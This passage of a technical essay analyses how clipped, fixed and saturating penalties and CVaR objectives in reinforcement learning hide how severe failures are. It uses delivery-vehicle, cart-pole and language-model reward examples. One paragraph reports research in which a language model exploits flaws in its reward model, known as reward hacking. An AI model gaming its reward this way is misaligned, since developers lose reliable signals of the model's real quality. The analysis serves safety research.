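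Massiani and colleagues also assume a deterministic environment, and they address non-zero risk directly. In their example, an agent can earn a reward of 1 by taking an action that leads to failure, and the designer is willing to accept this 10% of the time. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, it is indifferent, so failing every time is as good as failing 10% of the time. They conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. Where no policy is free of risk, they expect penalising failure to make the resulting policies worse at the task.

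*ROSARL* does cover random effects, by defining a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of failure. This definition applies even when failure cannot be ruled out, but it ignores severity. Suppose the delivery vehicle must take one of two roads, and 2% of trips on the back road end in a scrape, while 1% of trips on the motorway end in a fatal crash. Under this definition, the safe policy is to take the motorway, although its average true loss from accidents is 100, compared with 0.2 on the back road. A sufficiently large penalty is worse here than a small one, because it guarantees that the agent takes the motorway even if the other rewards favour the back road. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every unsafe state as maximally unsafe, even though breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and they suggest weighting the penalties in future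 work.

### A cost of 1 for any violation

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a cost for unsafe behaviour that is separate from its reward. The agent maximises its reward while keeping the average total cost below a threshold. Lagrangian methods, a common approach, turn the cost back into a penalty. They multiply the cost by a number, subtract the result from the reward, and raise that number during training whenever the total cost is over the threshold. If every violation has a cost of 1, the multiplier is a fixed penalty per violation. The algorithm, rather than the designer, sets its size based on how often the agent breaks the rules, not on how much harm follows.

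In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) mention a typical threshold of 25 for Safety Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks. Each time step in violation counts as 1 toward this threshold, whether a collision is gentle or violent, so an agent may average 25 such steps per episode.

Some benchmarks do grade their costs. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, present a faster benchmark with eight families of tasks, four of them adapted from Safety Gymnasium. Its costs are a mixture of fixed and graded:

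| Task family | What incurs a cost | Size of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Exceeding a speed limit | Fixed by default |
| Lift | Touching the floor with a restricted foot | Fixed for each foot |
| Reach | Touching a hazard with the robot arm | Fixed for each hazard |
| Circle | Leaving the permitted area | Fixed |
| Goal and Push | Hitting a solid hazard | Fixed |
| Goal and Push | Entering a hazard zone | Rises with depth in round zones, fixed in square ones |
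| Height | Rising above a height limit | Rises with the excess height |
| Pathway | Stepping into a hazard zone | Rises with the square of the depth |
| Pathway | Falling over | Fixed |

The graded costs are an improvement because an agent can learn that grazing a zone is better than crossing the middle. But they measure how far the agent has gone past a limit, which is only a rough guide to harm. The cost of entering a round zone is highest at the centre, and hitting a solid hazard incurs the same cost at any speed. In the Velocity tasks, the default cost is the same at 1% over the speed limit as at double the limit, though the tasks also offer a cost that rises with the excess speed.

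*CRAX* also shows that one fixed penalty weight carries over poorly between tasks. One of its methods subtracts the costs from the reward without adjusting their weight. It stayed within the threshold of 25 on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, but on only three at the middle level and two at the hardest. A Lagrangian version of the same algorithm, which adjusts the weight, stayed within the threshold on seven, eight and eight tasks, although its rewards were low. Adjusting the weight corrects a penalty that is too small for the task, but it cannot restore differences in severity that the cost function has already removed.

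Human safety labels can also remove those differences. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) train a cost function on human judgments because it is hard to write one that covers behaviour such as aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking. An evaluator watches a recording of the agent, the method divides the recording into segments, and the evaluator labels each segment safe or unsafe. A single unsafe moment makes the whole segment unsafe. The method uses these labels to learn a cost of 0 or 1 for every combination of situation and action.

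Chirra and colleagues justify this design with earlier findings that people give yes-or-no answers more easily and consistently than numbers. They also decided against basing a segment's label on the number of unsafe moments, since that tends to make labels less consistent. In tests on Safety Gymnasium and simulated driving, agents trained this way did nearly as well as agents that had the true cost function. But the method assumes an underlying cost anywhere between 0 and 1, and the label records only whether it is above zero, so an overtake that nearly kills someone and a slightly abrupt lane change can both end up with a cost of 1.

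One reply is that severity doesn't matter because no violation is acceptable. Wagner and colleagues take this view of safety-critical tasks, treating any non-zero cost as a catastrophic failure that the agent must avoid with certainty. They argue that a positive threshold such as 25 explicitly permits some unsafe behaviour. If zero violations are achievable, they are right that the agent needs no severity scale. However, their examples of violations include both collisions with people and breaches of speed limits, which are not equally catastrophic. They also prove that the idealised form of their method reaches the lowest achievable average cost, which is zero only if some policy never incurs a cost. If no such policy exists and each violation has a cost of 1, the method minimises the discounted number of violations and would send the delivery vehicle down the motorway.

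### Fixed penalties in language-model training

Language models often train on rewards that are just as coarse. *DCPO* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) trains models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0 for a wrong answer in that format, and −1 for any response in the wrong format. A correct answer in the wrong format thus scores lower than a wrong answer in the required format. The C stands for clipping, but the method clips changes in the model's probabilities, not rewards. Ignoring the size of an error is reasonable for mathematics exercises, where an answer that is slightly off is as wrong as one that is wildly off, but it would be a poor rule for medical doses, where the size of the error determines whether anyone gets hurt.

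Replacing the −1 with a much larger penalty for dangerous errors would have little effect, because DCPO builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method that largely cancels the size of a penalty. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and standardises their rewards by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The training experiments in *DCPO* use groups of 16. If 15 responses earn 1 and the remaining one earns −1, the bad response has a standardised score of about −3.87, and it would have the same score if its reward were −1,000.

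No response in a group of 16 can score below $-\sqrt{15}$, the same −3.87, so GRPO has a floor whatever the reward function. GRPO divides rewards by a different factor for each prompt, whereas dividing them all by the same factor would be harmless, as in the rescaled delivery example. If a group's only bad response is a formatting slip on one prompt and dangerous advice on another, both responses get the same score. DCPO also compares each response with earlier responses to the same prompt. This loosens the floor, but when every response to a prompt earns one of two rewards, the size of the gap between those rewards still cancels out.

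## Saturating cost functions

A saturating cost rises smoothly with the distance from a target and levels off at a maximum. Designers use it mostly in control tasks, such as balancing a pole, where an agent learns faster if it can tell how far off it is. Although the cost never quite stops rising, in practice it hides differences in severity nearly as much as a clip or a fixed penalty does. It also makes an agent that is already far from its target willing to gamble.

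### The PILCO cost

The standard example comes from PILCO (probabilistic inference for learning control), a method for training robots on very little data. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe how it works. PILCO learns a model of the robot that predicts a range of possible next states, each with a probability. It then simulates a policy in this model and adjusts the policy to lower the expected total cost. On a real cart with a swinging pole, it learned to swing the pole up and balance it after 17.5 seconds of experience. The cost of each step is

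$$c(d)=1-\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the target and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. Close to the target this is almost exactly $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$, an ordinary quadratic cost. Far away it approaches 1.

Classical control normally uses the quadratic cost at every distance from the target. Deisenroth and colleagues object that the worst deviation along a predicted trajectory then largely determines the cost. Early in learning, the predictions are very uncertain, so adjustments based on them are less useful. The saturating cost caps the cost of any predicted deviation at 1, which helps keep learning stable. Their argument is about unreliable predictions, but the cap limits the cost of real accidents in the same way.

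The width $\sigma$ depends on the task. In a simulated version of the cart and pole, the pole was 0.5 metres long and $\sigma$ was 0.25 metres. With the cart in the right place, the cost per step is 0.9997 when the pole hangs straight down and 0.98 when it is horizontal. The agent has to get the pole above horizontal before the cost falls by much.

### Gambling far from the target

How the agent treats uncertainty depends on which way the curve bends, given by the second derivative:

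$$c''(d)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(1-\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The second derivative is positive when $d$ is below $\sigma$, so the curve bends upward there and a spread of outcomes has a higher average cost than a guaranteed outcome at their mean. Beyond $\sigma$ the second derivative is negative, so the curve bends downward and the spread has a lower average cost.

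Suppose $\sigma=1$ and an agent must choose between a certain distance of 3 and an even gamble between distances of 1 and 10. The certain outcome costs 0.989. The gamble costs 0.393 or 1.000, an average of 0.697, so the agent gambles. Under a quadratic cost of $d^2$, the certain outcome costs 9 and the gamble averages 50.5, so the agent declines the gamble. It would also decline if the cost were the distance itself, because the gamble would average 5.5, compared with 3 for the certain outcome.

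PILCO approximates its predictions by bell curves. For a position along a line, with a mean $m$ away from the target and a standard deviation of $s$, the expected cost is

$$1-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{m^2}{2(\sigma^2+s^2)}\right).$$

If the mean's distance from the target, $m$, is no more than the cost's width, $\sigma$, any uncertainty raises the expected saturating cost. If $m$ is larger, the expected cost is lowest when the standard deviation is $s=\sqrt{m^2-\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma=1$ and $m=3$, this standard deviation is about 2.8. It lowers the expected cost from 0.989 with no uncertainty to 0.798, but creates a 24% chance of ending up more than 5 away from the target. The expected quadratic cost is $m^2+s^2$, so uncertainty always raises it.

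Deisenroth and colleagues treat the agent's preference for uncertain states as an advantage because it makes the agent explore without a separate instruction to do so. Early in learning, most of the uncertainty comes from gaps in the model, so the agent visits states the model describes badly and collects data that improve it. Near the target, the agent keeps to what it can predict.

Van de Sanden, Schoukens and Salazar (2022), in *A Data-driven Pricing Scheme for Optimal Routing through Artificial Currencies*, reuse the cost for road tolls and also mention that its flat part encourages exploration. This did little harm in their simulation of 500 commuters over 100 days. Only three days had worse traffic than they would have had without tolls, all of them in an initial phase of semi-random prices.

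Such exploration is sensible when the worst outcome is a fallen pole or a traffic jam, but riskier when some outcomes are disastrous. PILCO treats uncertainty about the model as if it were random noise in the world, so the expected cost is the same whether the spread comes from ignorance, which more data would reduce, or from a real hazard. Designers can counteract this by adding a cost for specific dangers. Deisenroth and colleagues mention an extension that discouraged collisions with obstacles. The robot kept its distance while its model was still uncertain and never hit an obstacle, even in training.

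### How flattening differs from clipping

Clipping assigns the same cost to all outcomes beyond the limit, whereas the PILCO cost keeps rising with distance from the target but levels off. With $\sigma=1$, the costs at distances of 5 and 10 differ by only about 0.000004. *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* (Amadio, Dalla Libera and colleagues, 2021) estimates a policy's cost by averaging 400 simulated runs. If the cost varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, that average has a typical error of 0.0005, more than 100 times the difference between the two costs.

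In single-precision arithmetic, which is common in neural networks, the saturating cost rounds to exactly 1 at any distance above about 5.9$\sigma$. All outcomes beyond that distance therefore get the same cost, just as they would with a clip.

Clipping preserves differences within its interval, whereas the saturating cost starts to shrink them well before it reaches its maximum. Over a long episode, the total cost is roughly the number of steps spent far from the target, much as clipped rewards add up to a count. A gentle failure and a violent one therefore have about the same total cost if they keep a robot away from its target for equally long.

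A wider curve moves the flat part further out. Quadrupling $\sigma$ in the example gives costs of 0.54 at a distance of 5 and 0.96 at a distance of 10, which an agent can easily tell apart. Amadio and colleagues tested such a change for a different reason. They suspected that a narrow curve is so flat far from the target that an agent that learns by following the slope gets stuck. In 50 repetitions of the cart-and-pole task, they compared a narrow cost with one four times as wide. The wide cost led to significantly better policies, most of which swung the pole up with a single oscillation. No policy trained on the narrow cost did so. Success rates after five trials were 82% and 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. Successful policies were equally precise with either cost.

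This suggests that designers sometimes choose a narrower curve than they need. However, a curve wide enough for a real catastrophe gives everyday errors almost no penalty. At $\sigma=1{,}000$, the penalty for a distance of 1 is 0.0000005.

### CVaR moves the gamble into the tail

CVaR makes the agent concentrate on high costs, which can correct its choice in the example. At a risk level of 0.5 or lower, the agent considers only the gamble's worst outcome, the distance of 10. That outcome has a cost of 1, so the agent takes the certain cost of 0.989 instead.

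But suppose the gamble ends at a distance of 10 only 1% of the time and at 1 otherwise, and the agent minimises CVaR at $\alpha=0.02$. Half of the worst 2% of outcomes are at 10 and half are at 1, so the average cost in the tail is 0.697 again, and the agent again prefers the gamble to a certain distance of 3. With the quadratic cost, the tail average is 50.5 for the gamble and 9 for the certain distance, so the agent declines the gamble. CVaR is still an average, taken over a smaller set of outcomes, so the flattening of the cost curve has the same effect within that set. Here, the agent accepts the gamble unless the chance of ending at 10 is at least 98% of $\alpha$. With the quadratic cost, the threshold is 8% of $\alpha$.

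A smaller $\alpha$ therefore makes the agent reject gambles it would otherwise take, but it will still risk any outcome that is rare enough. If the tail contains only distances of 5 and 10, the agent is nearly indifferent between them.

Deisenroth and colleagues also suggest adding a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to the expected cost to encourage exploration, which requires a negative multiple when the agent minimises cost. A positive multiple would penalise spread. With a multiple of 1, the original even gamble would cost 1.000, and the agent would decline it. But the standard deviation is calculated after the cost function has flattened large differences, so for an even gamble between distances of 5 and 10 it is only about 0.000002, and the penalty is negligible.

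### Other saturating curves

Several other curves level off in the same way. *Internalizing Geometric Law* (Cabral, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses an exponential curve and lists the Cauchy and sigmoid curves as alternatives. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is another common choice. The table shows the first gamble under three of these curves, each converted to a cost with a width of 1.

| Cost at distance $d$ | Certain distance of 3 | Even gamble on 1 or 10 | Gap between 5 and 10 |
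|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, $d^2$ | 9 | 50.5 | 75 |
| PILCO, $1-e^{-d^2/2}$ | 0.989 | 0.697 | 0.000004 |
| Exponential, $1-e^{-d}$ | 0.950 | 0.816 | 0.007 |
| Tanh, $\tanh(d)$ | 0.995 | 0.881 | 0.00009 |
| Cauchy, $d^2/(1+d^2)$ | 0.900 | 0.745 | 0.029 |

Every saturating cost in the table leads the agent to gamble. The Cauchy cost levels off most slowly and has by far the largest difference between its values at 5 and 10, though even that is small. The exponential and tanh costs are concave from the start, so unlike the PILCO cost, they don't make an agent cautious near the target.

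Cabral and colleagues chose a saturating reward to limit the influence of large errors. They train language models to turn descriptions of geometric figures into exact coordinates, which must satisfy many constraints. If the reward depends on the total squared error, one badly violated constraint can reduce it to almost nothing, however well the model did on the others. With one such reward, 60% of partly correct answers scored close to zero. The researchers therefore gave each constraint its own saturating reward and added these up. Models trained this way solved 2.3 times as many of the hard problems as models trained with rewards based on squared error.

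This design suits geometry and other mathematics exercises, where the size of an error hardly matters. It would be dangerous if one constraint were "do not hit a pedestrian", because with 16 constraints, even a gross violation of one removes at most a sixteenth of the summed reward. Cabral and colleagues noticed a milder version of the problem, in which a figure that satisfies 14 of 16 constraints is wrong but earns a high reward. They added a bonus for satisfying every constraint, which separates right from wrong figures but does not measure how wrong a figure is.

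### Reward-model scores through a sigmoid

Language-model developers often train a reward model on human comparisons and use it to score responses. The scores have no fixed limits, so many developers pass them through the sigmoid function,

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

which maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. Tanh is the same curve in different units, since $\tanh(x)=2S(2x)-1$.

Sometimes this just puts scores on a convenient scale. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses the sigmoid to normalise scores before training with GRPO. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) does the same for answers to harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, it uses a moderation service whose harmfulness scores already run from 0 to 1.

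*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewards should be bounded because very high scores often reflect flaws in the reward model, which the language model learns to exploit, and because large rewards destabilise the critic. The method takes the score of a new response, subtracts the score of a reference response written by the model before reinforcement learning, and applies a sigmoid to the difference. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference.

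In Fu and colleagues' main experiment, a small model trained on raw scores collapsed. After adjusting for length, a judge preferred its answers to the starting model's only 0.1% of the time. With the sigmoid, the figure was 71%. This is strong evidence for limiting high scores, and a separate test with only an upper limit on the reward also supports this. The case for a lower limit is much weaker. Fu and colleagues describe low scores as relatively safe to optimise and want the reward to rise quickly there, but the sigmoid is steepest at the reference score and flattens in both directions.

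They also tested the logarithm of a sigmoid, which has an upper limit but no lower one. For very bad responses, it falls by about one point for each point the score drops. The model trained this way won only 48% of comparisons. The method also compared scores with a higher reference level, so the experiment cannot show how much of this result came from the missing lower limit. The win rate is also a poor test of severity, because a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one each count as one loss.

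The sigmoid can greatly shrink differences between low scores. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) proves that, for scores between $-R$ and $R$, the sigmoid divides the gap between two scores by at least 4 and at most $3+e^R$. For $R=10$, the upper limit is about 22,000. The largest reductions occur near $-R$ and $R$.

Standardising rewards within a group, as GRPO does, restores their overall scale but not the relative gaps between them. Suppose three responses score 5, 10 and 15 points below the reference. Standardising these scores directly gives 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Applying a sigmoid first gives 1.41, −0.70 and −0.71, so the two worst responses are almost tied. The sigmoid is also convex below the reference score, and because it is a reward rather than a cost, this again favours gambles among bad outcomes.

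A steeper sigmoid comes closer to a fixed penalty. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) starts from a hard threshold, which gives many different responses the same reward, and softens it into a sigmoid with adjustable sharpness. It proves that if the user's utility function is bounded, some level of sharpness serves the user at least as well as training directly on that function. The theorem doesn't cover utility functions that allow unlimited harm.

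### Safety scores between 0 and 1

Some safety rewards are bounded from the outset. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the reward OpenAI used for GPT-5, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Fully compliant responses get a safety score of 1, borderline and minor violations get something in between, and all severe or definite violations get 0. The reward therefore reflects differences in severity among minor violations but not among serious ones. A safe but completely useless answer gets the same reward, 0, as detailed instructions for a weapon.

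Yuan and colleagues nevertheless report that the remaining safety failures were less severe than after training that only taught the model when to refuse. The grading of minor violations and the reward for offering general information instead of dangerous detail may each have contributed. The reward does not distinguish serious violations from catastrophic ones, so that distinction cannot have contributed.

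*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) sets the reward for harmful prompts to 1 minus the probability of harm estimated by Jev, a commercial safety judge. Keeping the probability worked better than rounding it to 0 or 1. The amount of harmful output that the judge confidently passed as safe rose in both training runs that used rounding and fell in all 11 that used the probability, although the fall was statistically clear in only seven.

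But a graded probability measures how likely harm is, not how severe it would be. A response that is certain to cause minor harm earns a reward of about 0, while one with a 50% chance of enabling a mass-casualty attack earns 0.5.

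## Which disasters a tail-weighted objective treats as worst

A designer who worries about rare disasters may train the agent on CVaR instead of the average return. When CVaR is computed from true values, it penalizes the policies that do the most harm in their worst episodes, but a floor on the reward makes it penalize the policies that fail most often instead. It can then rank a policy with rare fatal crashes above one with more frequent scrapes.

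### CVaR when every failure has the same return

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$. Each failure has a return of $-C$ and every other episode has a return of $g$, which is higher. If $p$ is at least $\alpha$, failures completely fill the worst fraction $\alpha$ that CVaR averages over. If $p$ is smaller, failures make up a share $p/\alpha$ of it and successes make up the rest. So

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\begin{cases}-C & \text{if } p\ge\alpha,\\[4pt] -\dfrac{p}{\alpha}\,C+\Bigl(1-\dfrac{p}{\alpha}\Bigr)g & \text{if } p<\alpha.\end{cases}$$

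The true loss of a failure does not appear in either case. In the earlier example of 100,000 trips with 1,001 accidents, the formula gives a CVaR of about −4.5 at $\alpha=0.02$. If worn brakes make ten of those accidents fatal instead of one, the formula still gives about −4.5, but the true CVaR falls from −9.5 to −54.5.

With true values, the average true loss of a failure would replace $C$ in the second case, so a policy's score would depend on both how often it fails and how bad its failures are. The floor removes the dependence on how bad they are. In the first case, the score doesn't depend on how often the policy fails either. At $\alpha=5\%$, a policy that fails on 6% of trips and one that fails on every trip both score $-C$.

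### A reversal

Suppose the delivery vehicle has to make its trips, and the designer is choosing between two policies. Policy A earns 1.2 per completed trip, and 2% of its trips end in a scrape. Policy B earns 1 per completed trip, and 1% of its trips end in a fatal crash. The floor is still −10.

| | Policy A (2% scrapes) | Policy B (1% fatal crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Average proxy return | 0.976 | 0.89 |
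| Average true return | 0.976 | −99.01 |
| CVaR of the proxy at $\alpha=5\%$ | −3.28 | −1.2 |
| True CVaR at $\alpha=5\%$ | −3.28 | −1,999.2 |
| CVaR of the proxy at $\alpha=1\%$ | −10 | −10 |
| True CVaR at $\alpha=1\%$ | −10 | −10,000 |

An agent that maximises the average proxy return correctly picks A, while one that maximises CVaR at 5% picks B. At 1% the two policies tie, so the choice depends on something unrelated to safety, such as the random starting point of training.

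The average gets the ranking right by luck, because A happens to earn more. For risk levels of 2% or more, B's CVaR minus A's is

$$\frac{p_A(C+g_A)-p_B(C+g_B)}{\alpha}-(g_A-g_B)=\frac{0.114}{\alpha}-0.2 .$$

The fraction reflects A's more frequent failures, and the 0.2 is A's extra earnings per completed trip. Lowering $\alpha$ gives more weight to the failures but not to the earnings. At $\alpha=1$, the plain average, A scores higher. Below about 57%, B scores higher until the two policies tie at 1%.

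Risk aversion therefore creates the error here. If A also earned 1 per trip, the average would already wrongly favour B by 0.11. Risk aversion would then only enlarge the error, widening the gap to 2.2 under CVaR at 5%.

Risk aversion can also correct a ranking error. For example, if one policy earns 1.5 with 3% fatal crashes and another earns 1 with 1% scrapes, the average proxy return is higher for the first (1.155 against 0.89), but CVaR at 5% is higher for the second (−1.2 against −5.4). On a compressed scale, risk aversion therefore helps when the policies with the worst failures also fail most often, and does harm when those policies rarely fail, which is the case people worried about catastrophes usually have in mind.

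A larger constant penalty is no remedy. With any $C$ above 18.6, the average proxy return favours B as well.

Flattening does somewhat less damage than merging. If the proxy penalizes a scrape by 9 and a fatal crash by 10, CVaR at 5% still favours B, at −1.2 against −2.88, but CVaR at 1% favours A, at −9 against −10. When failures fill the whole tail, their frequency no longer matters, and the small remaining difference in severity determines the ranking. CVaR favours A only at risk levels below 1.1%, so the designer would have to set $\alpha$ close to the probability of the fatal crash or lower.

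### The general argument

The problem is not specific to CVaR. It follows from three premises:

1. The objective depends only on the probabilities of the different proxy returns.
2. The proxy merges two outcomes, so replacing one with the other leaves the episode's proxy return unchanged.
3. Two policies differ only in which of the merged outcomes they cause. Where one policy has a scrape, the other has a fatal crash, with the same probability.

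Under these premises, both policies produce every proxy return with the same probability, so the objective must give them the same score. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) lists the measures that researchers commonly apply to the return: variance, Gini deviation (another measure of spread), VaR, CVaR, and two based on exponentials. All of them satisfy the first premise.

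When two policies tie, any other difference between them settles the choice. An agent that maximises the average proxy return will choose the policy with fatal crashes if that policy earns 0.01 more per trip or fails slightly less often.

Judging each policy by its worst possible return doesn't distinguish A from B. Under the proxy reward, both have a worst case of −10, as does every policy that can fail at all. The true worst cases are −10 for A and −10,000 for B.

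An exponential objective looks more promising because it gives bad returns rapidly increasing weight. The standard version scores a policy by

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\beta Z}\bigr],$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. With true values and $\beta=1$, A scores about −6.1 and B about −9,995. With the floor, no failure can contribute more than $e^{10\beta}$ to the average, whatever happened on the road, and B's score rises to −5.4. The objective now ranks B above A. It ranks them correctly only if $\beta$ is below about 0.095, where it behaves much like the plain average.

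A designer can avoid this conclusion only by making one of the premises false. One way is to add a separate severity signal, such as the energy of the impact, and limit its average, so that the objective depends on more than the proxy return. A signal of 1 for every violation would not work, because scrapes and fatal crashes would then have the same signal as well as the same reward. Letting the agent observe its impact speed is not enough either. The policy can react to that speed, but training won't encourage this unless the objective depends on the speed.

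Another term in the reward can also distinguish outcomes that receive the same penalty. In *Adaptive Insurance Reserving via CVaR-Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Macroeconomic Regimes*, Dong (2025) trains an agent to set an insurer's reserves. The agent's reward includes a flat penalty whenever reserves fall below a regulatory minimum, but other terms grow with the shortfall, so a large shortfall still scores worse than a small one.

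Extra terms can also favour the more severe outcome. *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation* (2021) gives the same constant penalty to a collision as to a near-collision, such as coming within a metre of the vehicle ahead. A separate term gives a penalty that grows as the car's speed moves further above or below the 50 km/h speed limit. When a collision or near-collision is unavoidable, that term favours staying close to 50 km/h over braking hard.

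If the proxy flattens outcomes instead of merging them, the second premise is only slightly false. When the proxy rewards for two outcomes differ by $\delta$, swapping one outcome for the other changes the average, VaR, CVaR, the worst case and the exponential score by at most $\delta$ each. With proxy penalties of 9 and 10, the swap changes each score by at most 1, even if the true difference is 9,990.

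The same reasoning applies to anything else that a distribution leaves out. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) minimises the CVaR of the cost in a single period of a system that runs indefinitely. They point out that this criterion does not distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters if the overall frequencies match. For a power grid or a hospital, the difference between ten scattered bad days and ten in a row could matter a great deal.

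### Ceilings and floors

Cutting off high returns affects CVaR very differently from cutting off low ones. An equivalent definition of CVaR, which Luo and Delage also use, shows why:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{y}\Bigl\{\,y-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(y-Z,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The best $y$ is VaR, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. A ceiling at or above VaR leaves every shortfall unchanged. A floor at $-C$ limits every shortfall to $y+C$, and the shortfalls are the part of the formula that reflects how severe an outcome is.

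*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on the fact that ceilings are harmless. The usual way to train on CVaR is to run a batch of episodes and keep only the worst fraction $\alpha$, which at $\alpha=5\%$ wastes 95% of the data. Return Capping keeps every episode but replaces any return above a cap $K$ with $K$, then maximises the ordinary average.

Mead and colleagues prove that if $K$ is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximises the capped average also has the best CVaR. The proof splits a policy's episodes into the worst fraction $\alpha$ and the rest. The worst fraction contributes at most $\alpha$ times the policy's CVaR to the capped average, and the rest contribute at most $(1-\alpha)K$, because no capped return exceeds $K$. The policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits, so any other policy with the same capped average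 must match its CVaR.

In the A and B example, B has the better CVaR at 5% on the proxy, and its VaR is 1. With returns capped at 1, A averages 0.78 and B averages 0.89. The cap removes A's extra earnings, which were the only reason the plain average ranked A first. Return Capping therefore makes the same mistake as CVaR and ranks B above A.

Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the method estimates it during training from the VaR of the current policy. In one test, the agent had to cross a maze by a short path past a guard or a longer path around him. The guard was there 20% of the time and imposed a random penalty. At $\alpha=5\%$ the longer path is best. All six runs with Return Capping learned to take it. None of the six runs with the standard method reached the goal, and a stronger version of that method found the longer path in two runs out of six. The results depended on the minimum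 value allowed for the cap. When this minimum was too high in the maze, the agent tended to settle for the short path.

A floor causes trouble for the training itself, as well as for the ranking. The standard method changes the policy in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le v}(R_i-v)\,G_i ,$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes, $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$, and $v$ is the VaR estimated from the batch. $G_i$ is the adjustment that would make the actions in episode $i$ more likely. Since $R_i-v$ is negative or zero, the update makes the actions behind the worst returns less likely.

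Suppose a batch of 100 trips includes seven scrapes and one fatal crash, and $\alpha$ is 5%. The worst five trips are the crash and four of the scrapes, so $v$ is −10. With true values, $R_i-v$ is −9,990 for the crash and 0 for every scrape, so the update discourages only what led to the crash. With the floor, $R_i-v$ is 0 for all eight accidents, so the update is zero.

This corresponds to the first case of the formula for CVaR with a floor, where failures fill the tail, so slightly changing their frequency does not affect the CVaR. Mead and colleagues expect this case mostly early in training, when the agent still fails often.

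*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a flat stretch at the bottom of the returns a tail barrier, and notes that any environment with discrete rewards is prone to one. The wider the barrier is compared with $\alpha$, the more likely training is to discard the agent's successes as well. The paper proves that the chance of avoiding this falls exponentially with the difference between the barrier's width and $\alpha$. However, sampling error can keep the update from vanishing completely, and *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014), an early paper on the method, reports no problem in experiments with discrete rewards.

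There are several ways around it. According to Mead and colleagues, the 2022 paper trains for the average return first and lowers $\alpha$ gradually. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) blends in a policy that ignores risk, so that some episodes in the tail have higher returns. Return Capping keeps its cap slightly above the score of a policy that does nothing. Luo and Delage add updates based on individual quantiles of the return, which can use all the data. These methods can make an agent fail less often, but they all use the same returns, so none of them can train the agent to fail less severely if the reward gives mild and severe failures the same value.

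### Crashes that the agent cannot avoid

Sometimes an agent can no longer prevent a failure but can still affect how bad it is. If every failure has the same penalty, the agent has no reason to limit the damage.

Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a reward with this in mind. They trained a simulated car to brake for pedestrians. When the car hits one at speed $v$, in metres per second, the penalty is

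$$0.01\,v^2+100 .$$

They explain that without the term for speed, the agent would not slow down when a crash is unavoidable. To discourage braking too early, the reward function also subtracts at least 0.1 for every metre per second of speed that the car sheds. If the crash penalty were a constant 100, braking before an unavoidable crash would only lower the total reward.

The speed term only partly fixes this. At the highest starting speed in the simulation, 60 km/h, it adds 2.8 to the penalty, so hitting a pedestrian at full speed scores less than 3% worse than barely touching one. Slowing from speed $v$ by one metre per second reduces the collision penalty by about $0.02v$. Below 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h, that reduction is smaller than the penalty for braking, so in an unavoidable crash the agent scores higher by hitting the pedestrian at about that speed than by braking further.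 In tests, the agent did brake fully in the remaining collisions, which full braking could not have prevented. Chae and colleagues did not train a version with a constant penalty for comparison.

Severity also matters when the agent can choose between different crashes. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, study three cars in a row. The first makes an emergency stop, the last brakes as hard as it can, and an agent controls the middle one. If the middle car brakes too gently, it hits the car in front, and if it brakes too hard, the car behind hits it. They measure harm as the sum of the squared relative speeds of the collisions. Two collisions at 5 metres per second count as 50, and one at 10 metres per second counts as 100. A fixed penalty per collision would reverse that order. Agents trained on this measure reduced total harm compared with an earlier method that uses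 constant braking, and avoided some collisions entirely.

CVaR strengthens the incentive against braking if the crash penalty is constant. Crashes lie in the tail, where CVaR can weight outcomes at up to $1/\alpha$ times their probability. At $\alpha=5\%$, the reward lost by braking just before an unavoidable crash can therefore count 20 times as much as it does in the average return.

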